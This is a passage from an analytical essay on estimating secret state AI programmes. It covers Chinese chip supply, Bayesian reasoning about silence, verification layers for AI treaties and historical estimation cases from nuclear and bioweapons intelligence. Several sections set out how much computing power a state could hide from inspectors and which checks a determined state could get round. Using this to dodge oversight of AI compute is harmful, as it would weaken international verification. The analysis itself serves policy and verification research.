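A building's power supply does not show how many chips are inside. Tom's Hardware reports in *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* that the Chinese company Z.ai has switched on a one-gigawatt data centre at an undisclosed location, using only Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, filling a gigawatt would take about 665,000 chips, more than four-fifths of the 812,000 that Huawei shipped in 2025. The site is therefore probably far from full, and chip supply sets a tighter limit than electricity. Epoch estimates that Huawei's total 2026 output will be about 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, with an upper bound of 6 per cent.

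Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American debate about China often mistakes resources for useful capabilities. One example is quoting a gigawatt as if it were a gigawatt's worth of working AI. Upper limits also go out of date. According to Epoch, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so an undated limit is of little use.

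### If the algorithms are better than outsiders think

The strongest objection to inferring capability from computing power is that a more efficient training method produces a more capable model with the same chips.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. According to Heffernan, the study's explanation is that this gap in computing power would normally produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese labs make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

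A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling is equivalent to a little over three months. Recovering six and a half months is therefore like having four times as many chips. An analyst who accepts this should multiply an upper limit on computing power by about four before using it as a limit on the models that someone could train.

The result for Horinger depends on which estimate in the table the analyst uses. Epoch's best estimate is 81,000 H100e, and four times that is less than a third of Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2, the site would need a method about 14 times as efficient as SpaceX's, which is hard to believe. The loosest assumptions give 479,000 H100e, and four times that is well above Colossus 2. In that case, a method 2.3 times as efficient would be enough, and nobody outside could rule that out.

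Distillation can bring a programme close to the best existing model but is unlikely to take it far ahead, because it needs a stronger model to copy. A secret programme that is well ahead of everyone else must have found a better method or have a great many chips. An upper limit on a state's computing power is therefore most useful for ruling out a large secret lead, and does little to rule out that the state has secretly caught up.

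Upper limits based on computing power are even weaker for everyday use. ChinaTalk estimates that running all of China's AI services, from chatbots to surveillance, takes the equivalent of about 237,000 H100 chips working continuously. The Horinger site alone has a third of that, so an army with exclusive use of it would hardly be short of computing power for its daily work.

For small, specialised systems, the limits rule out almost nothing. The Berkeley researchers trained their warship detector on ten Nvidia P100s, a chip released in 2016. Ten chips would not be visible in satellite images, and no estimate of China's total chip supply is accurate enough to show that ten are missing.

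## When silence counts as evidence

Even a careful count of chips leaves room for a large secret AI project. The usual reason for thinking that a particular country doesn't have one is that nobody has seen it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If the project existed, the public record would probably contain signs of it by now.
2. The public record contains no signs of it.
3. So the project probably doesn't exist.

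People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the phrase in June 2002 about the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. If bears tend to leave tracks, finding tracks in the snow around a cabin makes a recent visit by a bear more likely, so looking and finding none must make it less likely. But having no tracks to report is not evidence if nobody went outside to look. Nor is finding none evidence if a friend in the cabin sweeps away every track, because the snow would be clean with or without a bear.

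Rumsfeld's remark fell under the first exception. UN weapons inspectors had been out of Iraq since December 1998, so there had been little recent searching. By March 2003 they had been back for almost four months and had made hundreds of visits without finding weapons of mass destruction, so the slogan had become a much weaker reply.

The second exception covers governments that hide their programmes. Few hide them perfectly, so silence is usually still some evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Stephens cites, analysed the same problem with fossils. If two species share an ancestor, creatures intermediate between them must once have lived, but few animals become fossils and people find few of those. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of finding an intermediate fossil is 5 per cent if the species share an ancestor and 0.5 per cent if they don't. Finding one multiplies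 the odds of a shared ancestor by 10. Finding none multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.95, which hardly changes them. Sober therefore considers the slogan false as stated but reasonable as a warning that silence is often weak evidence.

One reply to Sober is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" still holds as a claim about objective evidence, because the probabilities in such arguments are often guesses. They are guesses for secret AI projects too, since nobody has measured how often such projects become public. Two sensible analysts can therefore draw different conclusions from the same silence.

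### How far silence moves the odds

Suppose 20 out of 100 countries have a secret project, and each project has a 90 per cent chance of having shown up in the public record by now. The public would then know of 18 of the 20 projects. It would have heard nothing about the other 82 countries, two of which have a project. The probability that a silent country has one is 2 in 82, or about 2 per cent.

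In general, with p for the prior probability that a project exists and d for the detection probability:

probability after silence = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Given public silence, the probability that the project exists is the chance that it exists and has stayed hidden, divided by that same chance plus the chance that there is no project.

| Detection probability | Prior 20% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
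|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 89% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 86% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 47% |

The right-hand column shows how the argument can fail even if both of its premises are true. If a project was 90 per cent likely to exist to begin with, and had a 90 per cent chance of being seen if it did, it is still about 47 per cent likely to exist after nobody has seen it. An analyst who leaves out the prior probability will miss this.

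An analyst who considers detection probabilities of 90 and 30 per cent equally likely should use the average, 60 per cent. With a prior of 20 per cent that the capability exists, silence lowers the probability to 9 per cent.

Such doubts matter more as the silence lasts. Suppose the 90 and 30 per cent chances of discovery apply to each year instead. After five years without discovery, an analyst who was sure the chance was 60 per cent a year would put the probability that the project exists at about 0.3 per cent. One who was unsure whether it was 90 or 30 would put it at about 2 per cent, because a project that has stayed hidden for five years is almost certainly hard to find.

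The formula also assumes that countries without a project never show signs of one. If a fifth of them did, the 2 per cent in the bottom row would rise to 3.

### Checking the two premises

The first premise, that signs would probably have appeared, depends on three conditions. The project must leave a trace, somebody must look in the right place, and that person must recognise what the trace means. If those chances are 90, 50 and 60 per cent, the detection probability is only 27 per cent. The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project went unrecognised for months because, although its slides were on a public website, few readers could have known that it was mainly a weapon.

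A search also can't rule out things it couldn't have found, such as the smaller data centres that Epoch AI's map mostly leaves out.

The second premise, that there are no signs, is often a judgement about which signs to count. Outsiders can see many large buildings that nobody has explained, and they know that thousands of chips have gone missing. An analyst who writes "no evidence" usually means that none of this seemed convincing, which is a weaker claim than saying there were no signs.

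Other governments may know what a government hides from the public. According to Antena 3's *Cum face China rost de cipurile AI interzise de SUA*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times investigation, China's Ministry of State Security has for at least two years run a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get restricted AI chips, partly by smuggling. The sources were current and former officials from several governments in Asia, Europe and North America. Some governments evidently knew things that the public didn't, though officials who speak anonymously about a rival's spies have their own reasons to talk.

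Even then, the silence was not total. In April the minister, Chen Yixin, had written in a Communist Party magazine about deepening the struggle against "blockades". An outsider could have read that as a hint or as routine political language.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

The most detailed estimates of a covert AI project come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put their AI chips in data centres that both countries can inspect. The agreement is only worth having if neither side can cheat on a large scale, so the group estimated how much China could hide.

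The analysis assumed that China would start diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States would carry out its part competently. It estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so this would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. The group's median was about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of discovery, and the scenario assumes a hidden project of about 500,000.

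Half a million H100e is only 0.25% of 200 million, but it is about six times Epoch's estimate for Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger. A state could hide a project that is very large by today's standards and still be far behind companies working in the open.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the group expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The untraced 1.5 per cent is just above the top of the range for a Chinese project. Rodriguez and Cox report the group's claim that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. All these figures come from the same group, so they count as one estimate. The group has also said that its members' intuitions about covert projects differed and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

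According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This holds only if the project doesn't get better algorithms from outside, which is partly why the scenario relies on strict limits on algorithmic research.

An outsider in December 2026 can't directly apply any of this, because no such agreement exists. The tracing would use customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, along with auditors in the factories. Without these, smugglers have taken chips equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s into China, by Epoch AI's estimate, much of it undetected.

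Outsiders can still use the formula to estimate, for example, the probability that China's government secretly owns a cluster of 500,000 H100e. Such a cluster would hold about a seventh of the computing power inside the country and, if built with Huawei's chips, would need roughly a gigawatt of power. Companies short of chips, power engineers and people who buy satellite images would notice some of this. With an invented prior of 5 per cent and a detection probability of 80 per cent, silence lowers the probability that the cluster exists to about 1 per cent.

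Silence is only weak evidence against a secret project with 5,000 H100e. Any large army has a reason to want one and could run downloaded models on the hardware, so a prior of 70 per cent seems reasonable. If the detection probability is 10 per cent, silence lowers that estimate only to 68 per cent.

The calculation for the large cluster also assumes that the state built something new. If it took over data halls already mapped under a company's name, there would be no extra building to find, and silence would be very weak evidence against even a large project.

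### Methods that need a state

Verification researchers have asked how governments could confirm that nobody is hiding a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on compliance with rules for AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The table adds a seventh method, tracing chip sales, and shows what an outside analyst could do with each.

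| Method | What it requires | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips that both sides trust | Nothing |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Entry to the data centre | Nothing |
| Sensors for power use and similar measurements | Entry to the data centre | Estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Legal protection and a safe channel | Publish what a whistleblower brings |
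| Interviews with staff | The host state's consent | Talk to people who have left |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Wait for a leak or an announcement |
| Tracing of chip sales | Records held by manufacturers and customs | Read court papers and trade statistics |

Most of an outsider's evidence comes from satellite images and open-source information, which Baker and colleagues class as less robust supplements to the six layers.

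Even governments don't have most of this yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress, while the methods that depend on people need relatively little preparation. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), verifying rules for data centres looks possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Verification looks much harder for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed inspection faces severe political obstacles. Silence about the software in a country's drones is therefore very weak evidence, and will probably remain so.

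The reliability of the people-based methods depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 500 people has a one in a thousand chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks within three years is 78 per cent. With 50 people it is 14 per cent. But one in a thousand is a guess, and some organisations keep secrets far better than that. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, at its peak, and the British public did not learn what they had achieved until the 1970s.

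Intelligence agencies don't always publish what they find. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent. The commenter was imagining a world that had already dismantled its advanced chip industry, where a hidden cluster would stand out, so the figure is probably too high for today. But suppose it is 70 per cent, and a government that finds a project reveals it half the time. A covert project then has a 35 per cent chance of becoming public this way. If both the agency and the public start with a 20 per cent estimate that a project exists, an agency that finds nothing would lower its estimate to 7 per cent, while the public, hearing nothing, would lower its estimate to 14 per cent.

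Outsiders can infer a little of what governments secretly know from how they behave. A government that had found a rival's giant secret computing cluster might impose sanctions without explaining them, or suddenly ask for inspections. Silence is weak evidence that it has found nothing, since it may also stay quiet to protect a spy.

### The record of nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have searched for hidden facilities for decades, with far better access than any analyst of secret AI has. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly all states without nuclear weapons agreed not to make them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well this worked.

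The older inspections focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The worst case was Iraq, which came close to building a weapon while under inspection. Inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings on the same site. The full programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In the formula's terms, the probability of detection was high for theft of declared uranium but low for a parallel programme, so it was a mistake to treat the inspectors' clean reports as evidence against both.

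Governments then adopted agreements called Additional Protocols, which make it much easier for inspectors to visit suspect places. The inspectors' own information is limited, so they still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to choose many of those places.

Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, and the system detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence. If there were three attempts, a system with only a 50% chance of catching each one would still catch all three one time in eight. A facility that nobody has found also can't appear in the record as a failure. The better argument is that a successful violation should eventually produce a bomb, and a bomb is hard to keep secret once it is tested. In every case that the older inspections missed, the state gave up its weapons programme or others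 discovered it before there was a weapon.

A state can use a powerful AI model for years without anything like a nuclear test to reveal it. AI chips are also harder to trace than uranium and plutonium, which are rare and radioactive, because a smuggled chip looks much like a legal one. Large computing clusters are easier to detect in one respect, since they need more power than an undeclared nuclear laboratory. But nuclear inspectors missed whole sites even with access, records and spies, so outsiders should be cautious about claiming a 90 per cent chance of detecting any but the largest AI projects.

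### Flyorov and the missing papers

Silence can also be evidence that a programme exists. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Stephens discusses, a guard dog doesn't bark on the night of a crime. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the culprit, because its silence would have been surprising if a stranger had come.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, made the same kind of inference in 1942. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything striking them. He visited the university library in Voronezh, near the front, to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no responses, and American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. The leading American researchers in the field no longer appeared in the journals either. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb,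 and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

He was right. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940, partly to keep them from Germany. Their silence was suspicious because almost 100 papers on fission had appeared in the year after its discovery. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the papers would stop if a secret weapons project existed, and a 5 per cent chance that they would stop without one, for example because physicists had moved to radar research. The likelihood ratio is then 16, which would raise a prior of 10 per cent to 64 per cent.

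The missing papers were good evidence that a programme existed and roughly what it was for, but not of its progress. When Flyorov wrote to Stalin, nobody had yet achieved a nuclear chain reaction, and the first American reactor ran only that December. Stalin's government also had better evidence, because Soviet spies had obtained British findings on the bomb in 1941. Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. Flyorov's inference is famous partly because it was correct, and other readers have presumably drawn wrong conclusions from gaps in journals that were then forgotten.

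### If AI papers stopped appearing

A drop in published AI research would be much weaker evidence today, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Suppose a secret state programme would still cause a visible drop 80 per cent of the time, but commercial secrecy alone would cause one 50 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 16 to 1.6, and a prior of 10 per cent would rise only to 15 per cent.

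Companies also have a reason to keep publishing. Another commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion points out that Google DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let researchers publish to attract them. Stopping altogether makes recruiting harder, so total silence is a little more informative than a gradual decline.

An analyst should therefore look for gaps in publication that commerce doesn't explain. If university researchers with nothing to sell stopped publishing on one narrow subject while work on neighbouring subjects kept appearing, competition would be a poor explanation. It would also be a poor explanation if several rival companies stopped publishing on a subject in the same month, or if a group of established authors stopped publishing without moving to a company. Flyorov had noticed that authors, as well as papers, were missing.

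The analyst must also check that the papers are really missing. In 2023 foreign readers lost access to parts of CNKI, China's main academic database, so papers that seemed to vanish may only have become inaccessible from abroad. The Chinese military's deleted requests for bids raise a similar doubt.

A public explanation can make a gap in publication uninformative. After the US government requested a pause in cryptography research, a drop in the AI companies' papers on the subject would be expected, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from it about what the companies or the government have found.

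## How past reconstructions compared with the truth

Nobody can yet check most estimates of secret AI programmes. But some older secrets came out after analysts had published estimates of them, so outsiders can now see how far off those estimates were, and often why.

### The American warhead count

The size of the American nuclear stockpile was secret for decades. In 1984 two independent researchers, Tom Cochran and Bill Arkin, published an estimate of it. According to Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*, alarmed officials called them in to ask where they got the numbers. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen later continued the work in the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

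On 3 May 2010 the Pentagon published a fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), which gave the official size of the stockpile as 5,113 warheads at the end of September 2009. The Pentagon has released several more counts since. Norris, Kristensen and their colleagues gave each of their estimates as one number, not a range.

| Date of the official count | Outside estimate | Official figure | Error |
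|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,200 (made in February 2009) | 5,113 | 1.7% too high |
| September 2009 | 5,100 (drafted in spring 2010) | 5,113 | 0.3% too low |
| September 2013 | 4,650 | 4,804 | 3.2% too low |
| September 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 1.3% too high |
| September 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 1.1% too low |

The analysts had many sources of information. The government had already declassified the totals up to 1961. Arms treaties required the United States to declare its missiles and bombers, and the maximum number of warheads each type could carry was known. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting nuclear warheads in the public interest* (2015) also lists congressional hearings, specialist magazines, confidential sources and thousands of freedom-of-information requests.

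Officials disclosed much of the rest. As Kristensen recounts in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, the government announced in 2004 that it would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half" by 2012, and said in December 2007 that it had already done so. The 2001 total was 10,526, half of which is 5,263. The government did not publish the 2001 total until 2010, so analysts had to estimate it, but anyone with a good estimate would have arrived at roughly 5,200.

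They were much less sure of what officials had not discussed. Even after the release, Norris and Kristensen (2011) could say only that 3,500 to 4,500 retired warheads were probably waiting to be dismantled.

The largest error in the table came from an official's percentage. The 2010 release gave the stockpile's peak as 31,255 warheads in 1967. In early 2013 Donald Cook, who ran the government's warhead programmes, told a hearing that the stockpile had fallen by 87 per cent from that peak, which would leave 4,063 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* reports that Kristensen, whose own estimate was 4,650, asked Cook whether he had meant 87 per cent. Cook said it was a mistake and that the reduction was about 85 per cent.

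The outsiders had caught an official's error, but they then trusted the correction in Cook's email too much. An 85 per cent cut leaves 4,688 warheads, which seemed to confirm their estimate. But a figure rounded to 85 could be anything from 84.5 to 85.5 per cent, which leaves between 4,532 and 4,845 warheads. The true number, 4,804, was also in that range, so the email was consistent with both numbers. In *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified*, Kristensen names the email as one reason their estimate was wrong.

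The last two rows are less impressive than they look, because after 2010 the analysts could start from an official count and had only to estimate the change. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* gives the 2020 figure as 3,750. Someone who assumed no change after that would have missed the 2023 figure by two warheads, whereas the expert estimate in *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* missed it by 40.

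### Soviet warheads

Estimates of the Soviet stockpile were much worse. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported that this was 12,000 more than generally believed, so the usual estimate of 33,000 was 27 per cent too low. Mikhailov also said Russia had more than twice as much bomb-grade uranium as outsiders thought.

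Mikhailov's figure may be wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives the Soviet peak as just over 40,700, which would reduce the error to 19 per cent. Russia has never published an account of its stockpile that would show which figure is right. The same Carnegie analysis puts the American peak at 31,700, within 1.5 per cent of the official figure.

The most likely reason for the underestimate is that treaties and satellites covered long-range missiles and bombers, while outsiders could not count nuclear artillery shells, air-defence warheads and weapons in storage. Analysts still struggle to count these weapons, and may now be overestimating them. *Atomic Accounting* (2012), from a British defence institute, argues that the usual unofficial estimates of Russia's short-range warheads could be far too high, and notes that the methods behind them are often opaque.

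American intelligence did better when it gave a range. In 1992 a CIA official told Congress that about 30,000 warheads remained, give or take 5,000. Mikhailov's figure for May 1993 was 32,000, which is within that range.

As with the bomber gap, analysts counted existing Soviet missile warheads fairly well but overestimated how many would follow. The Soviet Union had about 2,200 warheads on its long-range land missiles in the mid-1970s and was adding about 500 a year. At that rate, it would have had 7,200 a decade later. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections went as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. In 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data for a treaty, the Soviet total was about 6,600.

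### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons shortly after its leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme. American agencies suspected some of this. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a secret memorandum that the agency released in 2015 with most pages blacked out, describes research in secret institutes across the country. In a crisis, the institutes would send seed cultures to civilian microbiology plants, which could switch to making weapons within days or weeks.

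That was a good description. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus an island test site. The facilities included at least seven or eight standby plants, which together could have started producing thousands of tonnes within a year of an order.

The public got a poorer version. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress, the armed forces and the public, states that the plants able to make germs for weapons belonged to the Ministry of Defence. It describes the civilian microbiology industry as a legitimate producer of vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines. An outsider who relied on it would have missed the standby plants, which the agencies had described to each other a year earlier.

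The agencies were most wrong about scale. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. The figure is loose because it could refer to staff, sites or money, but nobody disputes that the agencies' estimates were far too low.

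Soviet officials hid their biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did some real medical work as cover. At one virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know officially that the work was for attack. In their history of the programme, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call American intelligence on it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

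The agencies overestimated some details. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. The Defense Intelligence Agency correctly blamed the laboratory, but it repeated reports of hundreds of deaths within ten days. The National Security Archive gives a toll of at least 68. The agency also believed that the Soviet Union had developed fungal poisons as weapons, but later research found no production of them.

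Defectors and their debriefers introduced errors too. Published accounts after 1992 described plague warheads on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence for such a warhead, and the bombers the Soviet air force equipped for germ warfare could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The stockpiles in 1990 still held only natural strains, although laboratories had worked on genetically modified ones for more than 15 years. Multiplying every earlier estimate by ten after Pasechnik's defection would have given roughly the right number of staff and sites, but a badly mistaken picture of the weapons.

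### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint judgement on Iraq's weapons. After the invasion, inspectors from the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and interviewed the people who had run the programmes. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the fullest official account of what went wrong, compares the agencies' judgement with the inspectors' findings.

| What the agencies judged | Stated confidence | What inspectors found |
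|---|---|---|
| Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade | Moderate | No attempt to revive it after 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make more | High that it had the weapons | No stockpiles and no mobile plants |
| Iraq was making chemical weapons again and probably had up to 500 tonnes | High that it had some | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |
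| Iraq had missiles that exceeded United Nations range limits | High | Correct |

Most of the biological row came from one man, an Iraqi in Germany whom the agencies called Curveball. He claimed to have worked on mobile germ factories, but he had made the story up. He supplied about 100 detailed reports on the factories. Two other sources supplied one report each, and a third had already been exposed as a fabricator. The agencies nevertheless attributed the judgement to "multiple sensitive sources", which an official would have taken to mean several independent sources, when there was little more than one. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that his stories also made chemical weapons analysts bolder, although he claimed no knowledge of chemical weapons.

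Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers had used, but analysts guessed that it might be a temporary structure put up to deceive them. They also took years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as a sign that Iraq had hidden the plants well, which meant that no failed search could count as evidence against the weapons.

Analysts treated the nuclear evidence similarly. Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies took for parts of uranium centrifuges. The tubes matched the metal and dimensions of those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

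In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had deceived them and had been much closer than that. The commission accepts that suspicion was reasonable in 2002, but concludes that it had become a presumption that Iraq had the weapons, so analysts wanted proof that it did not.

The agencies had satellites, intercepts and defectors, so these mistakes did not come from relying on public information. The WMD Commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The most accurate public statements came from inspectors. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff had established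 the forgery partly by looking up names on the internet.

### Tunnels in China

In the Chinese case, people working from open sources made the error. In 2011 a team led by Phillip Karber at Georgetown University studied reports of about 3,000 miles of military tunnels in China. Karber asked why a country with only about 300 warheads would dig so many tunnels. He suggested, only as a possibility, that China had as many as 3,000 warheads, but the press soon widely repeated figures of 1,800 to 3,000.

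James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), replied that a country afraid of a first strike might well build long tunnels for a small force. He cited the United States, which planned in the late 1970s to shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to hit. Zhang makes the same case from the Chinese side in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*. Tunnels are useful to both small and large forces, so their length is weak evidence about the number of warheads.

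The better reply to Karber's estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads was that China had too little plutonium. A modern warhead needs about 4 kilograms, so 3,000 would need about 12 tonnes. Independent estimates at the time put China's military plutonium at about 1.8 tonnes, enough for roughly 450 warheads. Arms Control Wonk (2011) complained that Karber had ignored this constraint, and Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, called his estimate wrong by an order of magnitude.

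China has never published its total, so the true number is still not public. The Nuclear Notebook estimated about 250 warheads, and in 2012 the commander of American nuclear forces said the arsenal was "in the range of several hundred". In 2020 the Pentagon put it in the low 200s. These figures agree partly because the Notebook's estimates for China draw on Western intelligence, so they are not three independent sources. The Pentagon now believes China has more than 600 warheads, but that growth came years later and does not show that Karber's estimate was right.

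### Figures that AI companies later published

AI companies sometimes release a number that outsiders have already estimated. These commercial secrets are a weaker test of whether outsiders can estimate classified capability, because companies rarely try to hide activity from satellites, their employees change jobs freely, and much of the hardware is sold publicly. Companies also choose which numbers to release, and usually pick flattering ones.

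In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical question to ChatGPT used about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the average as 0.34. The estimate was within 12 per cent of Altman's figure, but the two may not be comparable, because Altman did not explain how OpenAI had calculated his figure or which models and questions it covered. The mix of questions matters because a question that comes with a long document can use many times as much electricity.

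An earlier estimate, from 2023, was 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT request. It was the electricity that nearly 29,000 chips would use running ChatGPT at full power all day, divided by 195 million daily requests. People often cite it as a tenfold error, which may be unfair because the models and chips had changed by 2025. In August of that year, Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier, which implies about 8 watt-hours in 2024. An accurate estimate of this kind can become outdated within months.

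An outside estimate of the cost of training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more clearly wrong. Early in 2025 an Epoch researcher estimated that the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model practised on problems and learned from its successes, had cost about $1 million. In September DeepSeek reported that training R1 on top of an earlier model had cost $294,000. The estimate was more than three times that figure, mainly because outsiders had to guess how much text the model had produced while practising. DeepSeek's figure excludes failed experiments, salaries and the roughly $5.6 million for the earlier model's final training run.

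The worst miss was a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, who calculated that Google's automated search for a better language model design had caused 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. In 2021 a team of mostly Google researchers put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed average American data centres and older chips, which made their estimate nearly five times too high. They had also assumed that each trial used a full-sized model, when Google had used a small stand-in, which inflated the estimate by a further factor of almost 19. Each assumption was reasonable, but both errors raised the estimate, so they compounded. Google had an interest in a lower number, but its researchers gave enough detail for others to check the correction.

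These disclosures all concern inputs. No company has published a score for a secret model that outsiders had previously tried to estimate, so nobody has tested estimates of hidden capability in the same way. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest case, and in those reviews the hidden evidence was more worrying than the public evidence.

### What the accurate estimates had in common

American warheads were countable objects in a few known types. Treaty data gave analysts an independent reference point, and officials' percentages became useful once the government had published a total. The stockpile also changed slowly, and the government kept quiet about it but did not plant false figures. The estimates of German tank production had most of the same advantages. In Iraq, analysts had nothing to count, and the source that seemed to provide a reference point was lying.

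Having something to count is not enough for an accurate estimate. Soviet bombers were easy to count in 1955, but Soviet officials had arranged what observers saw. An analyst can rule something out without meeting all four conditions. One good anchor, the plutonium supply, was enough to reject the estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads. The next table applies the conditions to AI.

| Condition | American warheads | A country's AI chips | What a secret AI system can do |
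|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Warheads of known types | Chips, servers and buildings | Nothing, since copies of a model leave no trace |
| An independent anchor | Declared missiles and bombers | Manufacturers' sales, and power supply | Public models, which set only a lower limit |
| A known total | The 1967 peak, published in 2010 | World chip production, roughly | None |
| A stable subject | A few per cent of change a year | The largest sites more than double every year | New models every few months |

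Chips meet the first three conditions fairly well, so estimates of computing power can be useful even when their ranges are wide. AI companies' past disclosures suggest that a factor-of-three error is normal for estimates of anything that also depends on how a company uses its chips. Capability meets almost none of the conditions, so an analyst estimating it is in a position more like the agencies' in 2002 than Kristensen's in 2010.

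Agencies with classified access made the biggest errors described here, over Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles, biological weapons and Iraq. Open sources aren't necessarily better, because the agencies were trying to answer harder questions about states that were deceiving them, while the most successful outsiders studied a government that publishes a great deal about itself. But classified access doesn't guarantee accuracy, so an analyst shouldn't defer to an official estimate just because its evidence is classified.

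### Secrets that never came out

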